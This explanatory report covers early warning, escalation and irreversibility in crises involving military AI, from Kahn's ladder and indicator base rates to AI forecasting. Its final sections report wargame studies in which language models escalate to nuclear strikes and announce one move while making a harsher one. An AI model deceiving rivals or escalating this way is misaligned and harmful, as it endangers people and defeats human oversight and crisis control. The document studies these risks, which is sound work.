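# Early warning and irreversibility in crises involving AI systems

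## What a crisis is and where AI enters it

An international crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a raised chance of war and limited time to decide. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of the work surrounding such confrontations, including sorting intelligence, drafting options for commanders and helping some drones reach their targets. Any of these uses can start or speed up a dangerous turn in a crisis, because a system may produce false intelligence, give aggressive advice or act faster than people can follow. Whether people can intervene in time depends on how soon the trouble shows, how quickly they respond and how much time the crisis leaves them, all of which AI can change.

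### Crisis and escalation

Political scientists define a crisis more strictly. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, consider a state to be in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. All three conditions depend on what leaders perceive, and leaders who believe a false report may feel as threatened as if it were true. An AI system can therefore contribute to a crisis without controlling any weapon.

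*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The thresholds for what counts as significant are therefore subjective. They sometimes move, and one side often cannot tell where the other has drawn them. Strategists usually picture escalation as vertical, a rise in the intensity of the fighting. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, argues that contemporary crises also escalate horizontally, into new places or domains.

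Escalation is deliberate when a state means to raise the stakes to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send the enemy a signal. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. For example, a conventional strike might happen to damage part of an adversary's nuclear deterrent. Accidental escalation comes from mistakes, such as when a crew bombs the wrong target or strays across a border, or when leaders fail to set proper rules for their forces.

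The RAND study's remedy for deliberate escalation is deterrence; for inadvertent escalation, clear statements about thresholds; and for accidental escalation, training and discipline. The differences also matter for warning. Unlike a state that escalates deliberately, one that escalates inadvertently does not know it has done so, and the first sign it gets may be the enemy's reaction.

Escalation is AI-influenced when the output or action of an AI system changed what people or machines did next. It can be of any kind, and it can be hard to classify. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building that software has wrongly labelled a missile depot. The order was deliberate, but the labelling error was accidental, and the enemy may well see a calculated attack.

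### Kahn's ladder

The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top, divided into seven groups by six thresholds. Large conventional war is at rung 12, and the first use of a nuclear weapon is at rung 15, well below the middle. Kahn wanted to show that even a nuclear war might develop in steps, that leaders could climb down as well as up, and that they would face a decision at each rung before going higher. He presented the ladder as a metaphor and a teaching aid, and did not expect real crises to follow it rung by rung.

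Some readers have taken the ladder more literally than that. The historian Lawrence Freedman told *Prospect* magazine that it is "too neat" and can mislead people who see it without Kahn's explanations. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that states can skip rungs and that two adversaries can be on different rungs at the same time. The ladder has still been fairly accurate as a description. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) compared it with the first eight months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine and found a close match, though a handful of rungs were missing or came late.

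For anyone hoping to intervene, the useful part of Kahn's ladder is the pause at each rung, when leaders can see what has happened and choose what to do. Faster fighting can shorten that pause. According to the RAND study, any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. If a conflict climbs three rungs in the time a cabinet needs to meet once, leaders have in practice lost the chance to make the two decisions in between.

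### Four places where AI enters

**Sensing and intelligence.** Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data streams and intelligence for US commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a rise the official linked to the war with Iran. Another official said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. Both officials were promoting the system, and their figures cover its use and speed, not its accuracy. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a near miss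 in the same war that followed a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship.

**Advice to decision-makers.** A decision-support system gathers information, interprets it or recommends a course of action, while a person formally decides. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has used AI to support both planning and intelligence analysis for its operations in Iran. The US Army's stated goal for AI in command is ["human decisions at machine speed"].

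The phrase comes from the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. It describes the difficulty rather well, since the machine's speed does not speed up the person's judgement.

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm peace research institute, divides such systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next and those that recommend what to do. Even a system that only describes can push a leader towards a harsher conclusion through its layout and choice of words. SIPRI expects more failures in predicting an adversary's resolve than in predicting a missile's point of impact, because the point of impact follows from physics, while analysts or software must infer resolve from actions. With recommendations, the worry is that users will accept them without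 scrutiny, particularly when time is short. That worry grows if the recommendations come from a language model (an AI system trained on text that can answer, advise or, when given tools, act), because in some wargames such models have chosen more escalatory options than human players.

**Control of weapons and cyber tools.** Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Autonomy is useful in such a war because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Conventional attacks on these targets can affect nuclear forces, because the bombers can carry nuclear weapons and the radar exists partly to detect a nuclear attack. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 explicitly lists attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Scharre and Depp mention a defensive cyber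 use, American work to bring AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. SIPRI describes a hypothetical offensive use that would cause inadvertent escalation. A state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

**Agents acting on their own.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task for a user without waiting for an instruction at each step. On June 25, 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) also quotes a defence intelligence security official from outside that programme, who said that many offices were starting to deploy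 agents and that staff could build their own. The official called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. So far the agents in these military examples mostly search, sort and draft on their own. This still affects a crisis, because an agent that scans without prompting helps determine what a commander sees first.

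Most of these examples are American, but the trend extends to other countries. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, that process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. It also describes Chinese researchers who used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

### Where people still decide

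States' firmest commitments on military AI concern nuclear weapons. By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they intend to keep human control over decisions about nuclear use. China and the United States publicly agreed on this principle in November 2024. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step but say much work remains. Commitments on other military uses are looser. The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. No global agreement regulates military AI as a whole, and the Belfer Center finds overlapping sets of nonbinding principles in its place. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems intended exclusively for military use.

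These commitments concern who makes the final choice, but they don't guarantee that person enough time or sound information. According to SIPRI, the main danger of decision-support systems is that people stay in the process while the conditions they need to exercise judgement get worse. A president with sole authority to launch and four minutes to read a machine's summary satisfies the pledge of human control, but whether the president can do anything useful with that control depends on the time available.

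### From the first sign to the point of no return

An attempt to stop escalation runs through six steps:

1. Escalation begins.
2. A sign of it becomes visible.
3. Someone notices the sign.
4. Someone judges what the sign means.
5. Leaders choose a response.
6. The response takes effect.

The lag is the total time from an event until a response to it takes effect. Delay can arise at any stage in between. An AI agent may start probing a foreign network hours before any record shows its activity, and that record may then sit unread. An analyst may need to rule out a software fault, a minister may be asleep, and an order to stand down still has to reach ships.

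On the other side stands the point of no return, the moment after which no available response can prevent the outcome feared. Subtracting one time from the other gives the warning margin:

*warning margin = time of the point of no return − time at which the response takes effect*

A positive margin means that the response arrives with time to spare, and a negative one that it comes too late.

In a hypothetical crisis, a warning sign is visible at hour 0, and a duty officer notices it at hour 3. Judging it, deciding what to do and acting take another 4 hours, so the response takes effect at hour 7. If the point of no return is hour 12, the margin is 12 − 7 = 5 hours. If AI systems on both sides speed up the exchange of moves and bring the point of no return forward to hour 5, the margin becomes 5 − 7 = −2 hours, even though the sign, the officer and the government are unchanged.

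There are two obvious ways to make the response in the faster case take effect in time. If monitoring software detects the sign at hour 0, the response takes effect at hour 4 and the margin is plus 1. If the officer still notices the sign at hour 3 but the government then needs only 1 hour to respond, the margin is the same. AI might help with either, so it can lengthen the margin as well as shorten it. But faster detection is not always enough. If the point of no return came at hour 3 instead, and the response still took 4 hours, even instant detection would leave it an hour late.

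SIPRI suggests that several layers of human authorisation before any nuclear use could reduce the risk from technical faults and human bias. Extra layers give people more time before a launch, but if calling off an operation required the same layers, they would use up the time available to stop it. Whether they improve safety therefore depends on which action requires them.

In a real crisis, leaders can only estimate when they will reach the point of no return, and they may pass it without noticing. The strategist Thomas Schelling, a colleague of Kahn's at RAND, compared a confrontation to standing on a curved slope that grows steeper towards a chasm, where nobody knows quite how much riskier the next step is. If leaders estimate a margin of 5 hours with an uncertainty of 6 hours, they cannot be sure they have any time left. The margin also depends on which outcome they want to prevent,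 since the last chance to prevent a first exchange of fire comes earlier than the last chance to prevent a general war.

### Whether a sign existed and whether anyone could use it

Investigators often find after a disaster that there was a warning sign, but this does not show that anyone could have prevented what followed. In the faster version of the invented crisis, the sign existed from hour 0, the officer noticed it and everyone may have read it correctly, yet the response came 2 hours late. An inquiry that asked only whether there had been a warning would find that there had, and might recommend more sensors. These would help only if they cut the 3 hours before anyone noticed the sign.

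AI is likely to widen this gap between signs that exist and signs that people can use. Software can record its own activity in great detail, so a trace of the first wrong step may well survive. If the defence official is right about how hard it is to keep track of the agents, many such traces will be in logs that nobody reads in time. An investigator can use a record of events to establish whether a sign existed, but to judge whether it was usable, they also need to know who could see it and when, what that person had the authority to do, and how long that action would have taken to work.

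## How warning signs are chosen and how often they mislead

Intelligence services use indicator lists to set out which signs of escalation to watch for. An indicator is an observable event or measurement that raises the estimated likelihood of escalation. Analysts find indicators by working back from the act they fear to the preparations it would require. An army that plans to invade, for example, has to move units forward, bring up fuel and ammunition, and find transport. Analysts list these steps in calm times and then watch for them.

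### Building a list

According to Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, American intelligence services began compiling such lists informally in the late 1940s, around the time of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Grabo worked as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years. After North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 took Washington largely by surprise, an interagency Watch Committee began meeting every week, and it lasted for 25 years. Analysts call an item on the list an indicator and its actual occurrence an indication. Grabo thought "indication" was a good term because an indication suggests what may happen without making it certain.

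*A Study in Indications Methodology*, by Ramsey and Boerner, describes the list of 123 indicators that the US National Indications Center kept on the Soviet bloc in the early 1960s. Of these, 28 concerned intercontinental strike forces, 62 general military activity and 33 civilian life. The indicators included the forward deployment of long-range bombers, the spread of new cipher systems and the sudden recall of Soviet scientists from visits abroad.

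Ramsey and Boerner asked five experienced people to rate 28 of these indicators against seven possible explanations, which ranged from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A rating of +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the explanation, and −2 meant that it strongly counted against it. The judges agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. Their written reasons showed that some of the disagreement was about what the explanations meant. For a smaller set of eight indicators, surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation from limited to general war each had a distinct pattern of average ratings, while limited war and guerrilla war looked much alike. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a list to distinguish one danger from another, but the ratings reflect what five experts believed and don't measure how often each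 sign had come before a real war.

Military preparations usually make better indicators than political ones. Grabo points out that a state has to take very few political steps before it attacks, and can fake those more easily than it can hide an army. The German-Soviet pact of August 1939 made it clear to almost everyone that war was near, but Japan avoided any comparable step before Pearl Harbor. Some political signs can also be read in opposite ways. Ramsey and Boerner's judges associated a sudden softening of Soviet propaganda with general war, because Moscow might use it to lull the United States, but a hopeful leader would take the same change as good news. Grabo gives most weight to a sudden, massive build-up of forces beyond any defensive need, which she thinks is dangerous to ignore.

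### Leading, simultaneous and late indicators

Indicators also differ in when they appear. A leading indicator comes before the escalation, such as an army requisitioning civilian lorries before an invasion. A simultaneous indicator comes with it, such as tanks crossing the border, and a late one comes afterwards, such as casualty reports.

Grabo distinguishes strategic from tactical warning on the same basis. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Tactical warning comes when the attack is under way, or so close that the attacker can no longer call its forces back, and it helps commanders more than governments. The same event can be an early sign of one danger and a late sign of another. For example, a first exchange of fire is a late indicator of a border clash but may be a leading indicator of general war.

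The earliest signs tend to be the most ambiguous. A government that requisitions lorries could be preparing for an invasion, an exercise, a bluff or its own defence, and Grabo notes that attackers have often succeeded simply by calling their deployments exercises. New signs often stop appearing shortly before an attack, so a few quiet days in a crisis are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

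### Pearl Harbor and the argument about surprise

The classic study of missed warning signs is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called a clue to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading material around it noise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables in 1941. In one sent that September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of Pearl Harbor. The message seemed unmistakable after the attack, but at the time Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in other ports, and other evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia or to sabotage. Wohlstetter concluded that Washington had plenty of relevant material but could not pick it out from the noise.

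Other writers have disputed how much warning there was to pick out. The historian of codebreaking David Kahn objected that no intercepted message had named Pearl Harbor as a target. Grabo thinks that American forces could have avoided the disaster by using all their available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet. She traces such failures to collect intelligence back to judgment, because people who don't take a threat seriously don't send aircraft to look for it.

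In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued more generally that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes come most often from the leaders who receive the analysis, sometimes from the analysts, and seldom from those who collect the information. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders fit it to what they already believe. Betts also doubted the standard remedies. A service that warns more readily produces more false alarms, and its readers stop listening. If it appoints someone to argue the opposite case, colleagues soon treat this as a ritual.

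China's entry into the Korean War fits this argument. On October 3, 1950, Chinese officials told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. UN troops met Chinese soldiers in Korea in late October and took prisoners. By mid-November, an interagency committee in Washington had judged major intervention likely, though it could have said so more plainly. The allied advance continued until the main Chinese offensive struck, about a month after the first contact. More sensors would have made little difference. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani 2025) challenges the habit of classing each warning as either a success or a failure. Korea supports that challenge because the detection was good and the judgment was fair, but no response followed.

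Collection and procedure have also worked in some cases. In May 1942 US Navy codebreakers suspected that the Japanese designator "AF" meant Midway. They had the island's garrison report by open radio that its water plant had failed, and then read a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Admiral Nimitz believed them and had carriers waiting. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite compared Midway with Pearl Harbor and argued that better information explained much of the difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of collection, because the United States and Japan were already at war by Midway and leaders only had to be persuaded of where Japan would attack. In a crisis, leaders usually have to be persuaded that the other side intends to attack at all, and Betts's pessimism seems more apt there.

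### Why most alarms are false

Even a good indicator will give mostly false alarms if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that real escalation occurs in 1 week in 1,000, which is its base rate. If an indicator goes off in 90% of the weeks with escalation and 5% of the weeks without it, about 98% of its alarms will be false.

Over 100,000 weeks there would be 100 weeks of real escalation, and the indicator would catch 90 of them. There would also be 99,900 quiet weeks, and it would go off in 4,995 of those. Of 5,085 alarms, 90 would be real:

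*share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%*

A 5% false alarm rate means that the indicator raises an alarm in 5% of quiet weeks, not that 95% of its alarms are genuine. Because quiet weeks are so common, a watch officer using this indicator would see about 50 false alarms in 19 years and, on average, one real escalation. By the end of that period, officers would probably no longer respond to alarms urgently.

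Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Indicator catches every real case | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5% | 15% |
| Two independent indicators must both go off | 24% |
| Base rate rises to 1 week in 10 | 67% |

Cutting false alarms makes an alarm much more credible, while catching the last few real cases barely helps. Requiring two indicators works only if they are independent. Grabo describes "false confirmation", in which reports from apparently separate sources turn out to have the same origin, so the second report adds nothing. The last row is the most relevant to crises. An instrument whose alarms are nearly always wrong in peacetime may be right two times in three once a confrontation has begun, because the danger has become more common.

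An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. In the original example, it raises the estimated chance of escalation from 0.1% to 1.8%. That increase would easily justify a phone call or a second look at the evidence, though not putting bombers in the air.

### What statistical forecasting achieves

Researchers have tried to replace expert judgment about indicators with measured results. Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, built a weekly index of tension from newspapers. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014) explains that Chadefaux searched more than 60 million newspaper pages for articles that mentioned a country together with words such as "crisis", "clash" or "attack", covering 167 countries and every week from 1902 to 2011. Because the method uses what journalists thought at the time, it avoids hindsight.

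Conflict news increased well before wars began. Using only information available at the time, Chadefaux could predict the onset of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. The predictions beat earlier methods more than a year before wars between states and six months before civil wars. Helbing and colleagues add that the risk of war was higher when the amount of conflict news fluctuated more, perhaps because observers disagree most when the outcome is still open.

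The 85% figure is the best case. Chadefaux's earlier conference abstract gives figures that are easier to interpret. The method forecast over 70% of large wars, with false alarms in 16% of observations. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 country-week in 100 fell in the run-up to a large war. Only about 4% of the alarms would then be real. The method is still useful for deciding which countries analysts should look at more closely. It also compares well with investors' forecasts. *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used government bond yields from 1816 to 2007 and found that markets tended to underestimate the risk of war.

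The rarity of war causes problems both when researchers build a model and when they use it. HCSS's *Catching the Trigger* describes a model of conflict between pairs of states, month by month from 1995 to 2014, with 279 inputs. Peaceful months so outnumbered months with conflict that the researchers left many of the peaceful ones out of the training data. A model trained this way will overstate the chance of conflict unless its builders correct for the omission.

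The Violence and Impact Early Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, is the best-known conflict forecasting system in regular operation. It combines many models to publish monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometres across. VIEWS is good at predicting where violence will persist, but *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) reports that it still has difficulty predicting when conflicts will start, intensify, ease and end, which are the changes that matter most for early warning. Much of its predictive power comes from data on past violence, which is of little use where fighting has not begun. Croicu and von der Maase instead trained language models on news about particular pairs of armed groups, and these forecast escalation and de-escalation better than models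 based on conflict history. They tested only the 25 most reported pairs, so the result may not hold for conflicts that receive less news coverage.

More data about a country's background does not necessarily improve predictions of conflict. Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, grouped violent events in Africa into 5,659 chains of related conflict and matched them to 22 sets of data on climate, geography, economics, infrastructure and population. The conflicts fell into three broad types, which the researchers called major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic and spillover events. Knowing a conflict's type either made predictions of its size worse or made no difference. This suggests that adding plausible factors can make predictions worse, but the finding concerns the size of African conflicts and does not show that background data are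 useless for predicting whether a war between states will start.

All these methods work on a scale of weeks, months or years. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, long enough for about two readings of Chadefaux's index and at most one from a monthly system. Systems such as VIEWS also rely on hand-coded records of violence, which arrive at least a few weeks after the events. Governments can therefore use statistical forecasting to anticipate a dangerous year, which may persuade them to prepare, but not to predict that a confrontation will escalate on a particular night.

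### Language models as forecasters

Language models can read the news as it arrives, so they might be able to keep up with a crisis. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on the opening of the 2026 war in the Middle East. They chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, gave the models news articles published before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. Each answer had to include a probability. The war began after the models' training had ended, so they could not have learned the outcome in training.

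Each answer scored 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event had happened by the cutoff and 0 if not. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72. Their best category was economic effects such as gas prices, at 0.79, while they averaged 0.67 on both the crossing of escalation thresholds and political signalling. On the eve of the war they gave direct American strikes on Iran a probability of between 75% and 90%, which was a useful warning, but some of them also rated it fairly likely that Washington would prefer sanctions or diplomacy. Their worst result was an average of 0.18 on whether Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, because they gave high probabilities to a withdrawal that had not happened by the cutoff.

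Even these scores may be somewhat too high, because later news apparently slipped into the material. One sample answer, to a question set on February 28 about whether Iran would retaliate, mentions Iranian missile strikes that had already happened and a new supreme leader whose appointment Li and colleagues date to March 3. The researchers also warn against treating the test as a benchmark, because an event that had not happened by the cutoff might still happen later. Stronger models released since March may do better. For now, the test suggests that language models analyze crises decently but are weakest at judging where the other side's thresholds lie, which is the most important question for early warning.

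Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) are more hopeful about the longer run. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint study by Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, they argue that AI could give leaders more time to pre-empt a crisis or prepare for it. Its two main uses would be tracking risk indicators with more kinds of data and setting out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. They concede that no system in early 2025 could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Crises are rare and records of them are inconsistent, so there is little data to train on, and much depends on individuals who may act on impulse. Their plan starts with shared data standards, then adds a set of models to assist analysts, and ends with a simulation that would run thousands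 of possible paths to conflict.

Grabo's account of warning work may offer the best argument for automating some of it. She thought that the most accurate warnings came from reviewing weeks or months of old information, and that analysts in a crisis had no time to go back to the files. Software could search those files during a crisis and match today's odd report to one from March, turning a forgotten item into a leading indicator. It is less certain that this would provide more time overall. A system that monitors everything all day will produce more alarms as well as earlier ones, and leaders who ignored good warnings from people, as in Korea, may well ignore them from machines.

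### Signs that AI is driving an escalation

The indicators so far concern whether a conflict is escalating. A government would also want to know whether AI is contributing, because the remedy might then be to switch off or correct a system rather than to deter an enemy. The old method is harder to apply here because an escalation that starts with a software error, unlike an invasion, can begin without preparations or orders. Still, working back from the ways a system might change the course of a crisis suggests three possible indicators.

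The first warning sign is a report that nobody can trace to a source. One such report, a false AI-assisted one about a Chinese ship, led to the near miss during the Iran war. This sign is a leading indicator if staff check where a claim came from before it reaches a commander. They should also check whether several reports have a common origin, since a language model can reword one mistaken claim many times and make Grabo's false confirmation much harder to spot. The drawback is the number of false alarms. If a headquarters handled 2,000 machine-drafted reports a day and 5% had no clear source, staff would have to investigate 100 a day, nearly all of them harmless.

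Faster action cycles are another possible warning sign. If the interval between one side's move and the other's reply falls from ten hours to six and then to two, while the two governments meet no more often than before, people or machines at lower levels are making the decisions. At best, this sign appears as decisions move to lower levels, not before. It is also ambiguous, because frightened people also act faster. But each side can observe it in the other's behaviour as well as its own.

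A language model that has been discussing a crisis with an adviser for forty turns may recommend something harsher than it would have at the start, even though the facts are the same. Staff can check for this drift in minutes, before anyone acts on the advice, by giving the facts to a fresh copy of the model and comparing the answers. A difference could have an innocent explanation, such as a detail that emerged during the conversation. The test also misses any bias that the two copies share.

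Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these signs precedes a real escalation, and there are few cases to measure, so the base-rate calculation can't be done for them yet. Untraceable reports and drifting advice are also visible only from inside a government. A government can audit its own systems, but it will rarely know whether its adversary's leaders are acting on a machine's mistake.

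### The "AI Doomsday Clock"

Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* lists early signs of an AI crisis and proposes tracking them with an "AI Doomsday Clock", modelled on the clock the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to express the danger of global catastrophe. It would have three dials, for autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear systems and AI in cyber weapons, and midnight on any of them would mean an international crisis. All three dials would move in response to a treaty, a military incident, a new country acquiring military AI, or hostile acts below the threshold of escalation, such as repeated drone flights. Only one dial would move in response to events such as a technical advance, the use of a system in a new or unstable environment, or the start or end of a partnership. A public body would set the dials using public information.

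Separate dials are a sensible idea, since a dangerous development in cyber weapons might leave nuclear systems unaffected. But the clock has serious weaknesses as a warning instrument. Cohen does not define how large an event must be to count or how far it should move a dial, so two panels of experts could set the same clock very differently. The factors also change slowly. Technical advances and new military users of AI are now routine, and they would push the dials towards midnight and keep them there without showing which month or day was dangerous. Cohen expects that decision-makers may be reluctant to rely on a clock that uses only public information, and hopes that it would create public pressure instead, which is a reasonable aim for a campaign but does little to help a duty officer.

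The choice of dials is also out of date. Cohen leaves AI that assists decisions for a future model, citing estimates that it would not reach operational maturity before 2045. Armed forces already use such systems, and the near miss over the Chinese ship began with a false intelligence report, which none of the three dials covers. The design allows for more dials, so one for intelligence and advice would be easy to add. Making it useful would be harder, because someone would have to define events precisely enough for different observers to agree on whether they had happened.

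## When escalation shows in crises simulated with language models

AI has shaped few real crises so far, but researchers can easily simulate them. They give language models the roles of national leaders in a wargame, a mock conflict in which each side chooses its moves under fixed rules, and record every move along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Most of these researchers wanted to know how aggressive the models are, but their records can also help show on which turn escalation appeared, whether earlier turns pointed to it, and whether an observer could have known it was coming.

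### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could take up to three actions from a list that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They ran each of five models, all long since superseded, ten times in each of three starting situations. To score escalation, they weighted each action, from −2 for a step towards peace to 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for a nuclear strike, and averaged the daily totals across the eight countries.

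Average escalation scores were positive after the first day, even in the neutral scenario, where no country had attacked another, and no model lowered them significantly over the two weeks. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern that would have predicted these jumps. The jumps are sudden partly because of how the score is calculated. A nuclear strike by one of the eight countries adds 60 points to that country's score and 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 points to the average, so a single strike would raise an average of 10 points by 75%.

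The one steady trend was a rise in military capacity, which occurred with every model in every scenario. It would have been a poor indicator of coming violence, because capacity also rose with GPT-4 in the neutral scenario, where that model never chose a violent action.

Later researchers reused the design. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 benchmark, extends it from escalation to legal risk and moral harm.

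*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts, playing in 21 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All the teams played the same game, a fictional confrontation between American and Chinese forces near Taiwan. The game had only two moves, and between them a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, regardless of what the players had recommended.

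Comparing the two moves is a simple test of whether early behaviour predicts later behaviour. After an aggressive first move, 91% of human teams were aggressive in the second, as were 98% of GPT-3.5's teams and 99% of GPT-4's. After a restrained first move, the figures were 67%, 85% and 73%. Teams that began with restraint were less likely to be aggressive later, though most still were, and the difference was smallest for GPT-3.5. The measure is loose because Lamparth and colleagues counted even domestic intelligence gathering as aggressive, and the misfire gave every team a reason to react.

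Knowing who was playing did not help an observer either, because the models made much the same choices whether the instructions described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The length of the discussion did matter. When a model simulated a conversation between the players before deciding, its choices became more aggressive. This gives some support for checking a model's advice for drift during a long exchange.

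### Announced and actual moves

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides a much fuller record. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The states competed for territory, and a five-point lead ended the game.

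The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see. A major conventional offensive had a value of 80, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward 175, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

In each turn, the model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public announcement and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the following turn.

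Each announcement came out together with a move, so it could warn only of later moves. A player who spotted a danger on one turn could respond on the next turn at the earliest, just as the rival's next move took effect. Real leaders can telephone each other between moves, so the game's delay is longer than it needs to be.

GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced on 75% of turns, Claude on 72% and Gemini on 50%. Claude announced 84% of its moves below 200 accurately, but it went beyond its announcement on 70% of moves between 200 and 500 and on 60% of moves above 500.

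The pattern was harder to spot than these percentages suggest, because they cover only moves that turned out to be severe, and a rival hearing an announcement did not yet know what the move would be. Over all turns, Claude went further than it had announced only 18% of the time, so believing it was usually right, though not on the turns that mattered most. The rivals could see a record of the last five turns, with the mismatches marked, but Payne found that they still failed to adjust.

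### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. The deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior but barely affected the average moves of the other two models.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, median of its highest move in each game | 175 | 900 |
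| GPT-5.2, average move | 78 | 200 |
| Claude, average move | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini, average move | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75% of games with one. In a 15-turn contest for mineral rights, it was behind on territory in the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude had predicted another conventional offensive, citing five turns in which GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced.

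The deadline games also differed in other ways. Players read in one briefing that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat meant the end of their state and that they had to consider all options. Payne concedes that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. There is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered. In earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when nothing enforced the time limit, GPT-5.2 held back despite the same briefing.

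Having a deadline predicted whether GPT-5.2 would escalate better than it predicted when. Half of the twelve games ended within two turns of the limit, and the other half ended earlier, some much earlier. An observer who waited until the final days to watch closely would have missed the games that ended earlier.

### Rivals that named the danger and forecast restraint

In one game GPT-5.2 led a state that faced overthrow, with a limit of 20 turns. Payne describes its first 18 turns as a pattern of restraint, in which it tended to threaten more than it did. The game then ended like this:

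| Turn | Announced | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Major conventional offensive (80) |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725), which an accident raised to all-out war (1,000) |

On turn 19, GPT-5.2's announcement was accurate, but Gemini could not see it before choosing its own move. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it announced, and predicted an all-out conventional effort.

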